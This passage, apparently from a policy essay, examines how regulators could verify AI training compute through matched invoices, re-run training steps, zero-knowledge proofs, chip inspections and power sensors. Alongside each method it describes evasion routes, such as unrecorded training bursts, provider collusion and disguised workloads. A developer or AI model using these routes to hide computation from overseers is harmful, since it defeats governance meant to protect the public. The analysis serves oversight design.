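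This argument gives reason to trust the invoice, but the regulator needs to be able to trust the filing. A provider that has already collected payment for 7.4 million hours loses nothing by reporting 6.0 million to the regulator. The filing should therefore consist of the invoices themselves or come directly from the billing system, and auditors should be able to compare it with the payments the provider received. A provider that wanted to help its customer underreport would then need a second set of records and would have to hide the discrepancy from its accountants and the tax authorities. It would take that risk mostly for the benefit of the developer, which would escape the duties.

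### Evidence from tax collection

Tax authorities have the same problem as the AI Office, because the person who knows the true figure gains by understating it. They have used reports from a second party, such as an employer, for decades, and economists have measured the effect. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them, chosen at random. Evasion was low overall, except on the small share of income for which the authority had no report from anyone but the taxpayer.

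This pattern suggests that most Danes comply more because cheating would be hard than because they are unusually honest. But the experiment did not randomly assign whose income a third party reported, and people who report their own earnings, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. Pomeranz's study of value-added tax (VAT) in Chile avoids this problem by comparing different sales by the same firm.

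A Chilean firm pays 19% VAT on the difference between its sales and its purchases. Suppose a bakery sells $1,000 of bread to a café. The bakery could save $190 in tax by leaving the sale off its books. But the café wants a receipt, because it can deduct the purchase and pay $190 less in tax. If the two agree to hide the sale, the bakery gains what the café loses. A shopper can't deduct anything and has no reason to ask for a receipt, so sales to consumers leave no second record.

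The tax authority sent letters warning of a possible audit to about 102,000 firms, chosen at random from a sample of 445,734. Over the next four months, the median firm declared 7.6% more VAT than it would have otherwise. A neutral letter about the authority's website had no detectable effect, so the threat seems to have caused the increase. Pomeranz then looked at the 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms. The warning raised by 1.33 percentage points the chance that a firm would declare more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

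An auditor can find a hidden sale more easily if the buyer has a receipt, so a firm that was hiding both kinds of sale should have been quicker to correct its declared sales to other firms. Firms were not, and Pomeranz concludes that they were already declaring those sales more fully because they knew about the receipts. This inference is indirect, since nobody observed the evasion itself. Firms may also have read the letter as a warning about consumer sales in particular.

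In a second experiment, designed to find the mechanism, the authority picked 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that it suspected of evasion and told half of them that an audit was coming. After administrative delays and a large earthquake, it audited about 27% of the firms and used those firms' books to identify 2,829 of their suppliers and clients. Relative to suppliers of the unwarned firms, suppliers of the warned firms became 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier. Clients showed no significant change. This fits the bakery example. A firm that expects an audit insists on receipts for what it buys, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales.

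Two of the Chilean findings bear directly on training compute. First, the receipts apparently deterred evasion even though most of the firms kept their records in handwritten books, which the authority saw only if it audited them. A regulator might therefore get much of the benefit from requiring providers to keep invoices in a standard form, even if it collected only some of them. Second, among the 5,600 suspect firms, the receipt system was doing little until the authority announced audits, which is why Pomeranz calls the usual description of VAT as "self-enforcing" misleading. This makes the final step of the matching procedure essential, since the first four steps may not deter developers and providers who don't expect anyone to inspect their records.

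The comparison with VAT is weaker in one respect. The café loses money if the tax authority never learns of its purchase, whereas a company that rents out chips loses nothing if the AI Office never learns of a rental, as long as the customer has paid. The Danish case is closer, since an employer that reports wages also reports on someone else's obligations.

Pomeranz also found that larger firms responded less to the warning letters. This is consistent with a theory that large firms evade less because they have more employees who might inform the government, though much of the difference may arise because small firms sell more to consumers. If the theory is right, it is a reason to use large cloud companies as a second source, because billing staff, engineers and accountants would all have to keep quiet about a false filing.

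### Shared payment records in decentralised marketplaces

With a conventional cloud company, buyer and seller each keep their own books, and either could rewrite them before an audit. A decentralised marketplace that settles payments on a blockchain creates a single timestamped record that neither side can alter afterwards. A regulator can often read it without asking anyone's permission. If the developer attached its run identifier to each payment, software could add up the payments for a run while it was still under way. The provider couldn't report less compute than it was paid for, because the regulator would already have the payment record.

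The weakness of a marketplace's payment record is that it lacks legal names, and a developer can open as many accounts as it likes. If a developer pays for 6.0 million chip-hours from one account and 1.4 million from another, and registers only the first, the regulator sees two apparently unrelated customers and no gap between the two reports. The sellers may be just as hard to identify, and a single job could involve hundreds of them, so the regulator could hardly expect each to file separately. The platform would have to file for all of them, provided it is run by a company that can. Matching requires both payment records and customer lists, and for now these marketplaces have better payment records than the large cloud companies but worse customer lists.

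### Providers with a stake in the developer

Heim and colleagues caution that a provider and a developer have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when they are the same firm or have close financial ties, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. Their examples, which are among the largest in the industry, are Google, which builds data centres for its own models, and the partnerships of OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

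Such ties undermine the argument from price. An independent provider that leaves 1.4 million hours off an invoice loses $3.5 million. A provider that owns part of the developer recovers some of that, because its stake is worth more when the developer pays less. It also shares in whatever the developer saves by avoiding the duties. If the provider and developer belong to the same company, there may be no real invoice, only an internal transfer between departments.

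For these cases, Heim and colleagues propose more supervision of the providers. Regulators could make spot checks, protect whistleblowers, and keep a register of who buys advanced chips, which would show whether a provider had declared all its clusters. They could also license providers, require them to be sufficiently independent of their customers, or use competition law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest temptation. Where a developer trains on its own chips, Heim and colleagues accept that the regulator may have to inspect the data centre directly.

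## The case for checking the computation itself

Matching two reports doesn't help if both are false, or if one company owns both the chips and the model. A regulator that could check the computation itself wouldn't have to trust the reports.

Checking the computation itself is possible in principle because training is repeatable. A large run has perhaps 100,000 steps. In each one, the software takes the current parameters and a batch of data, measures the model's errors and adjusts the parameters slightly. Anyone who has the same parameters, data, program and random seeds can run the step again and see whether the result matches. If the steps lead all the way from the starting parameters to the finished model, the regulator knows the model's size and how many tokens it processed, and can put those figures into C ≈ 6ND. Checking the steps would make both figures hard to invent. The regulator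 would not need an invoice or a guess at utilisation, and the method would work just as well in a developer's own data centre.

Most of the techniques were designed for rented computing, where a buyer fears that the provider will do less work than it sold. A regulator can use the same check to detect whether a developer did more work than it declared, because extra training would leave the model with parameters that the declared steps don't produce.

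### Running the job twice

The simplest check is to give the same job to two providers and compare the results. If they differ, somebody has to find out who is wrong, preferably without running the whole job a third time. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, do this with refereed delegation, an older idea from cryptography that they adapt to machine learning. Several of them work at Gensyn, a company that is building a decentralised compute marketplace. Their procedure has five steps:

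1. The client gives both providers the same model, starting parameters, data and settings. Each provider trains the model and sends the referee a hash of the final state.
2. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they don't, each provider sends hashes of its checkpoints, the copies of the model's state that it saved during training. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which they differ.
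3. The providers re-run the stretch before that checkpoint, saving copies more often, and send the new hashes. They repeat this until the referee has found the first training step on which they disagree.
4. Each provider then sends hashes for the individual operations in that step, such as matrix multiplications, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
5. The referee runs that one operation itself and accepts the output of the provider that got it right.

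If the providers save 20 checkpoints per round in a run of 100,000 steps, the first round narrows the dispute to 5,000 steps, the second to 250, the third to about 13 and the fourth to one. Each provider re-runs about 5,300 steps, or 5% of the job. Saving 100 checkpoints per round would reduce this to about 1%, but for a model with eight billion parameters it would increase storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

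The referee needs only about a hundredth of the compute that running the model takes. The client could therefore be the referee, and *Verde*, Gensyn's own summary, suggests a smart contract or a jury of verifiers for the role.

The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be. But if every provider returns the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented from the same data centre. The method also costs at least twice as much as training once. A buyer might pay that for a small fine-tuning job, but probably no one would repeat a $100 million run to check a declaration.

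### Why honest copies disagree

Verde works only if two honest providers get the same result, down to the last bit. They usually don't, because chips round after every addition and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

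Different chips divide long sums among their processors in different ways, so their rounding can differ. Allen and colleagues note that even the same machine can give slightly different results on a second run. Hashes can't show that two results are close, so two honest providers would end up in a dispute. The referee's chip might round differently again, and the referee could then find against either provider.

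Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. This slows training because less of the work can be done in parallel. On an Nvidia A100, training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67% longer, and fine-tuning one with eight billion took 126% longer on a version of the chip with more memory. On an older and smaller chip, the one-billion-parameter model took 374% longer to train. All these tests used 32-bit numbers, and RepOps could guarantee identical results only when each provider used a single chip. Frontier developers train on thousands of chips, mostly with shorter numbers, so these measurements are weak evidence of how much exact repetition would slow their training.

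Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had proposed another solution in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The method is "optimistic" because the client accepts the result unless an auditor repeats the training and objects. The trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds, which usually removes the tiny differences between chips. When a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log. According to Arun and colleagues, training GPT-2 this way takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, less than with RepOps. But the log for a 1.5-billion-parameter version takes up 18 megabytes per step, or 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. The method also doesn't guarantee that the differences between chips stay within the extra digits.

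A checker can also accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) does this for disputes over the output of neural networks. It first measures how much the results of honest runs differ between chips for each type of operation, and counts only a larger difference as a disagreement. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to training in *OVIG*. They ran the same training on ten types of chip and recorded how much the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the parameters, differed from chip to chip. During an audit, a committee re-runs randomly chosen stretches of the job and rejects any in which the gradients differ by more than they would between honest runs.

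On four models with up to four billion parameters, OVIG detected every shortcut that Su and colleagues tried, such as skipping data or using less precise numbers. An attack they designed to stay within the tolerance failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. When they reused a tolerance in new settings, the committee's test rejected 1.1% of honest stretches at worst and 0.055% on average. The system added 14.3% to the computation, excluding the initial measurements. Days of undeclared training would move the parameters much further than rounding does, so a tolerance of this size should not hide that training. However, OVIG needs an honest majority on the committee and does not keep the provider's data private in a dispute.

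### How many steps to re-run

Sampling makes these checks affordable. Suppose the developer has falsified k steps, and the checker re-runs each step with probability q. A single false step escapes with probability 1 − q. If the checker draws the steps independently, all k escape with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 1%, the checker catches a developer that falsified 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the developer falsified 500 steps, the probability is 99.3%. This probability doesn't depend on the length of the run, so it is the same even when the 500 false steps are only 0.5% of a 100,000-step run.

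The developer must not be able to predict which steps the checker will re-run. It has to finalize its record of a step before it learns whether that step will be re-run, and it must not be able to abandon an unlucky run and secretly start again. The formula also assumes that re-running a false step always exposes it.

Even then, a developer that wants to under-declare has some control over k. Suppose its run takes 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it wants to declare just under 10²⁵. If it slips undeclared data into steps throughout the run, it falsifies thousands of them, and the sample will almost certainly catch at least one. But it could stop recording after some step, keep training, and then enter the result as the output of the next step. On a cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the hidden 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five days. The record would contain one false step, and a 1% sample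 would miss it 99 times out of 100.

One remedy is to re-run the steps in which the parameters changed most, as well as a random sample. Proof-of-learning, an earlier method, selects steps this way, although Arun and colleagues point out that researchers have found practical attacks on it. Another remedy is to watch the machines for activity that the record doesn't account for.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to avoid most of the re-running in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their method, proof-of-training-data, relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. The developer hands over its checkpoints and an ordered list of the training data, and the verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it. This works for declared data, but the verifier can't test for data it doesn't know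 about, and Liu and Sharma found in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that the method doesn't reliably detect added data. The method is therefore a poor check on training compute, because training on extra data is one of the simplest ways to use more compute than declared.

### A record that a cheating developer can't easily forge

Liu and Sharma built a system to let researchers prove what data they trained on, but a regulator could also use its records. A program called the prover runs alongside the training software. For each step, it records fingerprints of the data and of the model's state before and after. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can later remove a step or change the order. A random draw decides whether the prover re-runs the step, but only after the record is signed and linked. When training is over, a verifier needs one processor core to check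 the chain of records and confirm that the finished model belongs to it.

Liu and Sharma tested their system on models with up to two billion parameters, training on two Nvidia H100s. With 1% of steps re-run, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system does best when the chips spend much of their time exchanging data, because it can do some of its work then. When they inserted, removed or replaced training data, the detection rates closely matched those their theory predicted.

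The guarantee Liu and Sharma prove is weaker than the sampling formula in one respect. When the prover re-runs a step, it checks only a compressed fingerprint of the parameters and one parameter chosen at random. Someone who altered a few parameters in just the right way could leave the fingerprint unchanged, and the random choice would probably miss the alteration. In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, they searched for changes that would evade the fingerprint, and it caught all the ones they report. Days of hidden training would change most of the parameters, so the sampling formula is probably a fair guide for compute.

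Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer and the prover may collude. This suits a regulator, since the developer controls the machines that run both. The method still needs something the developer can't tamper with. In the formal version, this is a cryptographic proof that the prover's most sensitive component ran correctly. The 19% overhead was measured on a less secure version, which relies instead on a deliberately scrambled program that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't copy or alter. They gave an AI agent eight hours to forge a record, and it failed. They don't claim that the program would withstand every attack, and a developer with $100 million at stake could put far more effort into one.

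### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data that shows a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. A developer could use one to prove that it ran a training step correctly without disclosing the model's parameters, data or design. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it takes a great deal of computation.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a November review that includes its own measurements, gives proving times for fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1% of the steps would take ten times as long as the training.

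Part of the reason is that these proofs use a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes, and the job fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, which operation took longest depended on the type of proof and the length of the text, so speeding up a single operation won't be enough.

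In October, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided the computation needed to prove training by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer first commits to the finished model. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that the prototype covers. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so the method is fast but can't verify training compute. A regulator could still use it to test a secret model whose performance seemed too good for the compute declared.

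In their June 2026 design, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that proofs of training itself could become practical. Before the run, the developer publishes commitments to its training specification, starting parameters and dataset. The auditor picks some of the data at random, and the developer runs one step on it and proves that the step followed the specification. During training, the developer's chips hash intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes.

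The auditor can then challenge any step. The developer reloads its saved parameters, re-runs the step on its own chips and passes the results to a proof program. The program checks randomly chosen numbers against the published hashes and recalculates them. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the numbers in a matrix are wrong, checking 4,605 numbers has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing all the errors.

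Each proof also updates a running total of FLOP and shows that the total is still below the declared maximum. The auditor receives hashes and a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the parameters, the data or the specification.

The design's costs are mostly estimates, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million:

| Source of cost | Share of training cost | Basis |
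|---|---|---|
| Making calculations exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software |
| Storing recent parameters | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs for about 10,600 challenges, most of them small | About 0.33% | Estimate |
| Total | About 2–10% | Extrapolation |

The measured figure covers one way of dividing a model among chips, but large runs usually combine several. For one of these, the existing settings for making results repeatable reduce the speed of communication between chips by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of that loss.

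They estimate that a proof of a full step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. If the $100 million run has 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000, so the proof would cost 14 times as much as the step. The existing fine-tuning proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the step they prove. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on checking only a sample of each calculation.

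No one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months (mid-2029) if there is a coordinated effort on the open problems.

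Even then, the first version would cover only the pre-training of dense models in a single data centre. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training. The European total includes post-training, so such a proof would confirm only part of the declared figure.

### When the regulator does the checking

In a marketplace, the buyer specifies the job, supplies the data and receives the finished model. It can give all of this to a referee, and it has a reason to pay for the check because it wants the work done properly. When a regulator checks declared training compute, the developer under suspicion holds all the evidence.

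| Method | Who re-runs the work | What the developer must disclose | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verde | A second provider | Model and data | At least one more full run |
| OVIG | A committee, for sampled stretches | Model, data and saved checkpoints | 14.3% more computation (measured) |
| Training Witnesses | The developer's own machines | Starting state and finished model | Up to 19% more time (measured) |
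| The June design | The developer's own machines | Hashes and proofs | 2–10% of training cost (estimated) |

With Verde, the regulator would have to choose the second provider, because two providers chosen by the developer could truthfully confirm a job that was only part of the run. The developer would therefore have to entrust its data and unreleased model to a company it didn't select. OVIG has the same problem, and its committee would give more people access.

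With the other two methods, the developer re-runs the steps itself, so the regulator needs no large cluster. Training Witnesses lets a developer keep its training program and data secret, but the verifier needs the finished model. This is not a problem for a company that releases its models openly, but one that keeps its parameters secret would have to trust the regulator to protect them, so it would probably prefer the June design.

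The developer pays either way: if the 19% overhead carried over to a $100 million run, which nobody has tested, it would cost up to $19 million, while the June design would cost $2 million to $10 million. An honest developer would gain little beyond being able to show that its declaration is true, so few are likely to volunteer. The records also have to come from the run itself, so a regulator would have to require them before training starts. It couldn't request them after becoming suspicious of a finished model. A provider's billing records, by contrast, exist whether or not anyone has planned an audit.

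A regulator that cares only about compute could run fewer checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit limited to the compute total would cost $15,000 to $25,000 in proofs, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges. A developer that wants to understate its compute has to train a larger model than it declared, use more data or run more steps. A few challenges would reveal a larger model because its parameters don't fit the declared dimensions.

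Suppose the developer hides extra data, training on α times as much as it declared. A randomly chosen batch is then on the declared list with probability 1/α, so Q checks catch the developer with probability 1 − α^(−Q). If the developer that wants to pass off 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 10²⁵ does so by hiding data, then α = 1.3, and 18 checks would catch it with 99% probability.

Neither Training Witnesses nor the basic June design establishes that the starting parameters are untrained. A developer could begin with a model already trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and prove only the training that came afterwards. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to generate the starting parameters from a published random seed, so that anyone could generate them again and compare. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a similar extension in mind but don't consider it ready.

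Extra steps are harder to find because the developer writes the record. It could train for five days without recording anything, or publish a consistent set of hashes for a smaller run that never took place. Hashes prevent a developer from changing its record later, but they can't show that the record was true to begin with. The June design therefore needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. In its stronger version, the auditor attaches a device to the cables between the developer's machines. The device hashes the data that passes through, and the proofs must match both those hashes and the developer's own.

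The chips in a large cluster exchange data at every step, so the device can also count the steps. If the record lists 100,000 steps and the device counted 130,000, the auditor can see without cryptography that something is wrong. This count would reveal the five days of hidden training, which a 1% sample would miss 99 times out of 100.

The device can't detect data that moves between chips inside the same machine, or any activity in a cluster that doesn't have one attached. It also isn't ready to install, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still need open hardware that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second and a reliable way to match the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the calculation. They also assume that the developer and the device don't collude, so the auditor would have to make sure that nobody tampers with the device during a training run, which can last months.

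## The case for measurements that neither side controls

A device on the cables would be useful because it would keep records that the developer doesn't write. Most of the other evidence comes from the parties to the transaction. The provider issues the invoice, the developer saves the checkpoints, and a marketplace's benchmark runs on a machine that the seller controls.

Even honest records can't show that no other computing took place, because an invoice covers only one rental and a proof covers only one run. To rule out other computing, a regulator has to start from the chips, because a known number of chips can do only a limited amount of work in 90 days. It can then observe the chips with its own instruments and ask the owner to explain how they were used.

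### Inspecting a sample of chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design of this kind, modelled partly on nuclear inspections. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Governments would use it to check large training runs by companies or by each other:

1. Governments keep track of who owns each data-centre chip, starting at the few factories that make them.
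2. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software saves the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript of training that leads to that snapshot.

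If a company owned 100,000 H100s and secretly ran 314 of them at full speed for a year, those 314 would perform 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A randomly chosen chip would have only a 0.3% chance of having taken part and saved a snapshot. But if inspectors checked 771 chips over the year, fewer than 1% of the total, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip. Finding a run of that size among ten million chips, each three times as fast, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

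The logs would also help catch a developer that declares a run but understates it. A check of 1% of the recorded steps would almost always miss the five hidden days of training on a cluster of 16,384 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 39% chance of saving one during those five days. Inspectors who read the logs of five chips would then have a 92% chance of finding a snapshot from the hidden training, which none of the declared steps would produce.

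The design has unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lack the security features that the logging needs. The chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no simple way for their software to detect whether it should be logging. Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers find one. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, so the inspectors have to look for physical damage as well as read the log.

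### Declared work, undeclared work and unknown clusters

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that a regulator has to check. If all four are true, nobody has used a large amount of AI compute in breach of the rules. They match three types of technical evidence to each claim:

| Claim to check | Evidence from the chips themselves | Evidence from network taps | Evidence from power meters and other sensors |
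|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work happened as stated | Chips sign certificates of what they ran | Logged traffic fits the declared work | None from sensors, so trusted chips re-run samples |
| The declared work follows the rules | Tests run securely on the same chips | Tests run on separate chips | Tests run on separate chips |
| Known clusters did no other large jobs | Certificates cover everything the chips did | No traffic is left unexplained | Measured use matches declared use |
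| There are no unknown clusters | Chips refuse to run forbidden work | Inspectors track chips from factory to destruction | Sealed servers refuse to run forbidden work |

The methods in the last row for taps and sensors are interchangeable, because neither instrument can detect a cluster it isn't attached to.

For a declaration of training compute, the first claim is about accuracy and the last two are about completeness. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. A regulator could verify a declared run perfectly and still miss a larger run in the next building. Escrow, matched invoices and re-run training steps help mainly with the first claim. The strongest argument for outside measurement is that a buyer and a seller have no commercial reason to prove that the seller's other chips were idle.

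Baker and colleagues add three sources of evidence that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These can help with all four claims and need little new technology. Large models involve many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a developer could restrict a hidden run to a small, loyal group, which can shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

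### Accounting for the chip-hours

A regulator can use compute accounting to check that known clusters did nothing beyond what was declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as adding up the verified uses of a data centre's chips and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. The data centre passes if the remaining compute is too little for a forbidden training run.

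Take a cluster of 20,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, over 90 days (7.776 million seconds). At 50% utilisation it can perform

20,000 × 7.776 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up about 13% of that. The regulator therefore has to verify that about 87% of the capacity went to other work, or to none, before it can rule out a hidden run above the European threshold. The share depends heavily on the size of the cluster:

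| H100s in the cluster | Capacity over 90 days at 50% utilisation | Share to verify before excluding a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
| 5,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 49% |
| 20,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 87% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 97% |

For the largest cluster, the regulator must leave less than 3% unexplained, which is hard to achieve with any physical measurement. The smallest cluster doesn't need checking on its own, but eight like it could together do as much computing as the 20,000-chip cluster.

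The regulator also has to convert declared work into chip-hours. Suppose the developer used the cluster of 20,000 chips to train a declared model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the training accounts for 27.8 million of the cluster's 43.2 million chip-hours. If the developer actually achieved 60%, it needed only 23.1 million and could have used the difference for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues would therefore assume the best utilisation achievable in practice. An honest developer with slower software would then be unable to explain all its hours, so they suggest that the regulator help it become more efficient.

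The regulator can use physical measurements in two ways. It can estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, though chips often repeat calculations to save memory, which makes the estimate less accurate. Or it can record the pattern of power use that a permitted job produces and count only the hours when power use matches that pattern.

A regulator can account for some jobs without identifying them. Scher and Thiergart would divide some chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could still answer users' written questions, since text takes up little data, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, in which groups usually have to exchange far more. The regulator could therefore account for the group's hours without seeing any code. The slow connections would hamper services that handle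 video, and the method might stop working if developers find ways to train over slower connections.

### Which instruments exist

Inspection is the most mature of these methods. Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that countries could begin such inspections within a year. Countries could limit connections between groups of chips just as quickly, mostly with existing network equipment. The main obstacle to both is getting permission to enter.

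Companies also sell chips that can sign a statement of what code they are running, which others can check. Nvidia's H100 does this with a feature called Confidential Computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would withstand a determined owner. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Fixing a hardware flaw may require replacing the chips, and they calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A cheaper option is to put a separate secure processor in a sealed box with the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take two to five years to develop.

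Network taps for this purpose are still mostly designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for the links between a data centre and the outside world, meant for existing sites with 100,000 chips or more. It could catch someone sending a secretly trained model out of the building, but the regulator would need more taps between the servers to see a training run that stayed inside. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes taps inside the data centre. They would send the regulator only hashes of the traffic, and the owner would keep the data. The regulator could later pick some hashes at random and have the data behind them examined in a sealed-off computer system. The draft's target cost is under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%.

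Researchers made the most progress in 2026 with power measurements, because a sensor outside the chip doesn't depend on the owner's software. A classifier that learned from labelled examples could distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, according to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). When training was disguised in one particular way, the classifier caught only 48–88% of it until its developers added another test.

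Kimpson instead set an alarm using only recordings of permitted work, with no examples of training, so that it would flag anything different. He clamped a current sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and collected 23.4 hours of data from a small language model. The alarm flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, under each of the five disguises he tried. On a separate test day, he hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary requests to the model. The alarm detected them all, after a median of three seconds, and went off wrongly once in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

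The weak point is the recording of permitted work used to set the alarm's sensitivity. Kimpson's recording lasted about 28 minutes. When he added a minute and a half of training to it, the alarm missed all of one type of hidden training, and there was no sign that anything was wrong. The regulator would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, which means seeing the code at least once. Kimpson's tests also used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the operator in them did not adapt its disguises to the alarm.

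It is easier to recognise training than to measure how much of it took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a power meter alone sets only a weak limit on hidden computation, because the energy needed for an operation varies with the number format and the data, both of which the owner controls. In the worst case, meter readings can't rule out a hidden job as large as everything the machine could openly have done in the same period. The limit becomes much tighter if the regulator can also re-run the declared work and restrict how the machine operates.

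A regulator may not be able to attach a sensor to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for undeclared training in the power use of a whole site instead. This would require far fewer sensors, but a hidden job's power use is mixed with that of everything else in the building.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to compare these approaches. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that many of them are not ready for use at scale. Current versions of confidential computing are usually unsuitable for training the largest models, and producing evidence of how much computation a training run used still needs research. The participants were more confident about proving which model is running, because developers also have commercial reasons to want this.

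Experts disagree widely about how long it would take to build verification into hardware so that rival states could rely on it. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, the most optimistic estimate was two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it can't be done. A regulator that supervises companies has an easier task, because a company is less able than a government to corrupt the chip supply or silence its staff.

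### Auditing how companies divide their compute

Before the sensors are ready, a company could start this kind of accounting by letting in outside auditors. Lifland (2026) proposed this in November for the AI Futures Project, a research group, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Leading AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research and development, safety research and answering customers' requests. The auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support.

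Lifland wants to make it possible to slow the development of more capable AI, and he thinks companies should start slowing it as soon as they can. Rules for doing this might cap the share of compute that a company spends on AI research or require approval before a large training run. He argues that nearly all such rules depend on the same audit, because a company could evade any of them by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

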